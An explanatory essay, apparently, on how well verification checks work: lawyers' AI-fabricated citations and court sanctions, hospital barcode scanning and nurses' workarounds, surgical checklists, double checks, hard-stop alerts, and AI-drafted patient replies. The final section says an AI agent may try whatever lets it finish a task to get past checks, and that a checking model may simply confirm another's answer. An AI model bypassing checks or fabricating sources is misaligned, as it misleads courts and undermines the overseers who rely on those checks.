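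A $3,000 penalty can be a weak deterrent. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to look up each of 60 citations. The five hours of checking would cost $2,875 at the $575 hourly rate that Failla accepted for MacMull. Weighed against that cost alone, a $3,000 fine would deter a lawyer from skipping the checks only if the chance of being fined was above about 96%.

In practice, lawyers do have incentives to check AI output. They can generally bill clients for the time, and they risk a damaged reputation, bar discipline or an angry client if they miss an error. But a lawyer who works for a fixed fee or has a deadline that night may still be tempted to skip the check. The retired judge Halgren writes in *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* that the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, also doubted that reprimands and small fines were enough.

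### What the rising count can show

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, including 1,492 in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases.

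The table combines this count with the one on Charlotin's page from May and two from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total keeps rising, but the pace has been steady since December. The new rules in New York and Florida took effect only in June, so they can't account for this. The pace also depends on how quickly people find decisions and report them to Charlotin.

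The rising total doesn't show that certification fails either. In an invented example, lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year. Fake citations appear in 1% of them, and courts detect a fifth of these, which makes 20 cases. The next year lawyers file 50,000 such briefs, and the count rises to 100. This could happen in two ways:

- The rules had no effect. The share with fake citations is still 1%, and courts still detect a fifth.
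- The rules halved the share to 0.5%, but courts now detect two fifths.

Both AI use and detection have probably risen. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and judges have read about many earlier cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because better detection should also have turned up many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. But few people have a reason to recheck the citations in a closed case.

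The database also has no comparison group. It leaves out briefs that nobody challenged and doesn't record whether the court had an AI rule. Adding that information wouldn't be enough, since courts may adopt rules because they have had more trouble with fake citations, and judges with a rule may look harder for such citations.

For a better evaluation, researchers could randomly sample briefs from courts with and without a rule, from before and after the rule took effect, and look up every citation. Florida would be a good place to try this because, until June 2026, several of its judicial circuits had their own AI disclosure and certification orders and others had none.

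### Asking for the source instead of a statement

A court could require evidence for each citation, such as a link to the decision or a copy of it. A lawyer can make a false statement with one click but can't give a working link to a decision that doesn't exist. A clerk could notice a missing decision in seconds, and the filing software could test every link and reject the brief if one failed. This would turn the promise into a query gate and would probably have stopped Feldman's 14 invented cases before they reached the judge.

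Copies are weaker evidence than links because AI can write them too. When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* challenged the lawyers, they submitted copies of the opinions they had cited, which ChatGPT had also generated. Hopkins describes a case with AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers exposed them by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places. For the same reason, a link has to lead to a database the filer doesn't control.

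Providing evidence also takes more work than signing. Sixty decisions of 20 pages each would add 1,200 pages to a brief. Links take up less space, but some decisions are available only in subscription databases, as Feldman complained. Failla agreed that access can be a problem but called it a red herring in Feldman's case, since the correct Himmelstein decision was published and other briefs had already cited it. For people without a lawyer or a subscription, the court could accept a copy and look up the decision itself.

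As a less burdensome alternative, the National Law Review suggests lawyers consider keeping a record of their verification. A court could ask for this record only when it has doubts, or for a few randomly chosen briefs. But unlike a link, the record is the lawyer's own account unless the research software creates it.

Links alone wouldn't have caught most of the errors in Hersh's brief, because the cases were real. Elrod says that false quotations from real cases are now a common form of the problem. Software could have searched each decision for the quoted words, as Claude Code does with a file, and this would probably have exposed the fabricated case quotations. But the brief also said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed sanctions against a lawyer, when the decision upheld them. A link to the case would have worked, and there was no quotation to search for, so someone had to read the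 decision to find the error.

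## Barcode scanning, checklists and double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have better data on their checks than courts do. Before and after a check became compulsory, researchers have observed nurses and counted wrong doses, and have followed surgical patients for up to 30 days. Most of this evidence doesn't involve AI, but it comes from people doing their ordinary jobs, unlike the experiments with meals and mazes.

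### Scanning before giving a drug

In a hospital with barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's package before giving a dose. The software checks both against the patient's electronic record and raises an alert if, for example, the drug, dose or time doesn't match. This is a query gate much like the register rule for bank details. According to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*, the share of US hospitals that scan at the bedside rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016.

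*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) studied the effects of bar-code scanning in a teaching hospital that was introducing it. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, some on units with the system and some on units without it. The researchers also reviewed 3,082 cases in which staff had copied a doctor's order into the medication record.

| | Without the system | With the system |
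|---|---|---|
| Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Doses with such an error that could have caused harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Orders transferred wrongly | 6.1% | 0% |

The system prevented roughly one error per 21 doses and one potentially harmful error per 67. Doses given too early or too late also fell by 27%, but potentially harmful timing errors did not fall significantly.

These figures give an o × c of about 41% in the formula for escaped errors, assuming nurses would otherwise have kept making errors at the old rate. The effect is large for a check that takes seconds, but well over half of the errors still reached the patient. A scanner can't detect that a patient didn't swallow a tablet, and it detects nothing if the nurse doesn't use it.

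The study didn't assign units to the system at random, so other changes in the hospital could have contributed to the fall in errors. The hospital also introduced the electronic record at the same time as the scanners. The record probably explains why transfer errors disappeared, and it may explain part of the fall in other errors.

Scanning doesn't seem to slow nurses down much. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, Barakat and Franklin (2020) observed drug rounds on two similar surgical wards of a British hospital, one with scanners and one without. Rounds took about the same time on both. Nurses without scanners checked the patient's identity 74% of the time, and those with scanners did so more often. Some of that difference could come from the staff, since the study covered only two wards. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology*,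 pharmacists at a children's hospital thought scanning saved time because it could replace a manual check by a colleague.

### Workarounds at the bedside

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five hospitals actually used their scanners. They observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings and analysed the systems' logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround, counting any departure from the rules or the designers' intentions, including not scanning.

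One of them involves no skipped scan at all. The computer that belongs to the scanner stands on a cart:

1. The cart is too big for the patient's room, or its cable ties it to an outlet outside, so the nurse leaves it in the hallway.
2. She scans the medicine there.
3. She takes the medicine and the scanner into the room and scans the patient's wristband.
4. The computer finds that the medicine is for a different patient and displays an alarm.
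5. The alarm is on the screen in the hallway, where she can't see it, and she gives the medicine.

Sound might still have warned her, but switching off the audio alarms is another workaround on the list.

Here the query ran and the comparison was correct, but the result didn't reach the nurse. The software also couldn't stop her, because it controls the record but not the medicine. Claude Code's harness makes the edit itself, so when it blocks an edit, the file doesn't change.

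Other workarounds leave a log that looks perfect.

| What the nurse does | What the log suggests | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a copy of the wristband attached to a doorjamb, a cart or her own belt | She identified the patient | The patient in the bed is someone else |
| Scans one tablet's package four times instead of four packages once | Four identical tablets | One tablet has a different strength |
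| Records the dose before the patient takes it | The patient took the dose | The patient never swallowed it |
| Scans a 10 mg syringe of morphine and gives the 4 mg that the doctor ordered | The patient received 10 mg | The record is wrong by 6 mg |

The systems also let nurses override an alert, or record a dose without a confirming scan, if they give a reason. Koppel and colleagues counted these overrides at four of the hospitals for December 2005. Nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 recorded doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases.

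The 10.3% override rate differs from the rate of workarounds. It leaves out the nurse who scans a wristband on a doorjamb, because her scan succeeds. It also includes sensible overrides, such as when the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets but the software accepts only a single 40 mg tablet.

The researchers found 31 types of cause, many of them practical. Labels were smudged or torn, batteries failed, the wireless connection dropped, and patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some nurses didn't want to wake a sleeping patient to scan the wristband. Some of the evidence comes from reasons the nurses entered themselves, and they may have used problems like smudged labels as excuses. But the researchers also saw many of these problems on the wards, and they blame the systems' design and poor fit with the work more than the nurses.

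These causes also suggest fixes. If a third of the overrides on a ward are attributed to the same unreadable label, the pharmacy can replace the label. Staff at the hospitals met to review the alerts and overrides and discuss solutions. A company with a register gate could review its refused updates in the same way. If an agent repeatedly fails to find a supplier, it may have the wrong spelling, or the register may be missing an entry.

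### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing. The checklist is a weak human checkpoint because nothing physically prevents the surgeon from starting without it.

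*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell by almost half when eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. Many countries quickly adopted it. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, so Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) could test it across the whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

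| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

Both studies compare patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist. Their results can't both be what hospitals in general should expect from it, and the difference has several possible explanations.

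**Ontario's teams may not have done the checks.** Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but each hospital reported its own figure, usually based on a report from a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. The Hospitalist headlined its account of an editorial by the Harvard safety expert Leape *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In the earlier study, which had a trained data collector at every hospital, teams carried out all six measured steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests that Ontario's hospitals were counting something easier.

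Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell sharply among patients with a complete checklist but not among the others. They warn against reading much into this, since which patients got a complete checklist probably explains a good part of the difference. A team trying to save someone who is bleeding to death may well skip the checklist.

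Poor use is therefore a plausible but slightly too convenient explanation, because it can excuse any disappointing result. It also matters less to a ministry deciding whether to make the checklist compulsory, because if hospitals respond to a mandate by ticking boxes without doing the checks, that is one of the mandate's effects.

**The Ontario study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.** Its best estimate is a 9% fall in the odds of death. If that were real, Ontario would have avoided about 60 deaths in the three months studied. But so few patients die that even 200,000 operations aren't enough to distinguish a fall of that size from chance, and the confidence interval runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The fall of almost half found in 2009 is well outside that interval, so the study's size can't explain why it failed to find an effect that large.

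The eight hospitals may have improved because staff knew they were part of a study, which often makes people work more carefully, rather than because of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues reply that results didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, and that outcomes rarely change this much in under a year. The first reply is only partly convincing, since staff knew about the study either way.

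One of the eight hospitals carried out all six measured steps for 94% of its patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped in ways the six steps don't capture. For example, it introduced team briefings, which this hospital hadn't formally held before and whose use the researchers couldn't measure. The improvement may also have had nothing to do with the checklist.

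Confounding is a weaker objection to the Ontario result, because surgical outcomes tend to improve over time and that trend would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

**Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain.** In the 2009 study, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%, and the share whose identity and operation the team confirmed aloud rose from 54% to 92%. A hospital that already does these things gains little from a reminder. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four poorer hospitals. In the four richer ones, which included one in Toronto, they fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. But complications fell clearly in the richer hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's administrative data may have missed such a change, since they are less reliable for complications than for deaths.

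The 2009 study probably overstates what the checklist achieves by itself, and the Ontario study shows that a mandate may add little when each hospital reports its own compliance. Neither study measures the checklist's effect in a rich hospital where an outsider confirms that teams do the checks. According to Urbach and colleagues, no randomised trial had shown by 2014 that the checklist works.

### A second nurse who already knows the answer

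For high-risk drugs, many hospitals require two nurses to check the details before one of them gives the dose. The second check is most useful when it is independent. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and should receive 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 180 mg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and calculates 315 mg. If she asks her colleague "21 kilos times 15 is 315, right?", the colleague confirms the multiplication, and the child gets almost twice the correct dose. If the colleague instead reads the weight from the chart and does her own calculation, she gets 180 mg, and they notice the discrepancy.

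A double check leaves two signatures whether or not the second nurse checked independently, so *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Koppel and colleagues also found second nurses who confirmed a drug without looking at it. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match also depends on both people checking independently.

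Staff can leave out most of a double check even in an exercise about drug safety. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid in a simulated room with planted errors. The typical participant performed one of the seven items in the double check. 48% checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. They still detected or avoided six of eight hazards, so they were paying attention. But only 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the one in the record. A working barcode scanner makes that comparison every time someone uses it properly.

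*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the second check was independent. Some may therefore have compared a single check with a single check plus an extra signature, which would provide little evidence about the effect of two independent checks.

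In the same article, the risk of missed doses was 30% lower where staff double-checked the prescription. The second check may not explain all of the difference, because staff who make time for it may also be more careful or less busy.

Hospitals could also reserve the second check for the drugs most likely to do serious harm. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking only these drugs during preparation detected errors more effectively than double-checking all drugs. The units that chose this policy may differ from the others in other ways, but the result fits the signs of approval fatigue in Anthropic's experiment. The survey also cites advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to use double checks selectively so that they don't become a ritual.

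### A hard stop that delayed treatment

When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, prescribing software usually displays a warning, which doctors often dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order instead. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It appeared when a doctor tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic, and the doctor could override it only with extra effort. The control group used the hospital's usual system.

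According to Penn Medicine, the two groups triggered 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group, so the hard stop was very effective at changing what doctors did.

But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed. The group had 194 alerts, so the new alert stopped about 85 more orders than the usual system would have, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment.

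Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine states that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people".

The trial's measure of success is also a problem, because it counts a desired response whether a doctor avoids a dangerous combination or gives up on a drug the patient urgently needs. The four delays may therefore be among the successes. And 342 alerts are far too few to show whether the alert reduced bleeds, which was its purpose.

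Wan and Bolton's worry that strict constraints make a system less resilient was justified here. An emergency override would help, but nurses who had an easy one used it for one dose in ten. An override should be harder to use where a delay would do less harm. A company can use a strict gate for payments, because a supplier can usually wait a day while someone checks the account number. A hospital can't delay treatment of a serious infection that long, so it would do better with a quick override that requires a reason and sends the case to a pharmacist for review.

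### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Hospitals now also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician has to approve each one before it goes out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. In the trials with real patients, which mainly used GPT-4, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own replies. Many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but the measured time savings were inconsistent.

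Doctors can edit a draft without verifying it, so this result may be less of an improvement on the 97% approval rate in Claude Code than it appears. The studies commonly measured how much of the text changed. By that measure, a doctor who shortens a draft but leaves in a wrong dose looks more careful than one who checks every statement against the patient's record, finds no errors and sends the draft unchanged.

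Researchers could directly measure the share of errors doctors catch by planting some in the drafts, such as a wrong dose or an outdated test result. They should probably repeat the test with newer models. GPT-4's drafts needed so much editing that doctors had to read them closely. A model that writes better might make fewer errors, but doctors might also read its drafts less closely.

An AI-written note of a consultation is harder to verify than a reply, because its source is a conversation. If the software keeps no recording or transcript, a doctor who has to sign the note in the evening takes responsibility for it but can check it only against her memory.

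### From the ward to the AI agent

The scanner result applies best to tasks where software can compare exact values, such as account numbers. Even there, a company shouldn't expect its errors to fall by 41%, because that figure depends on which errors nurses make and how many of them a scanner can detect. An AI agent makes different errors.

A company can design its payments system to prevent some of the workarounds nurses use. If the system won't save a mismatched number, the check doesn't depend on someone noticing an alarm, as it does when a scanner's alarm sounds in a hospital hallway. An agent also can't reuse an old search, as a nurse can reuse a copied wristband, if the system accepts each search only once and for one supplier. Neither measure helps if people can still pay the supplier through another system.

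Nurses and AI agents also bypass checks for partly different reasons. A nurse who overrides the scanner often knows something the software doesn't account for, such as that two 20 mg tablets make a 40 mg dose. An agent may have no such knowledge and may try whatever lets it finish the task. It therefore makes sense to let the agent request an override but have a person approve it, as long as requests are rare enough for the person to review them properly.

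Some companies now have a second AI model check the first one's work, and they face the same problem as the two nurses. If the second model receives the first one's answer and reasoning, it may confirm that 21 times 15 is 315. It is better to give the second model the question and the source but not the answer, and have ordinary software compare the results. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread a chart in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.
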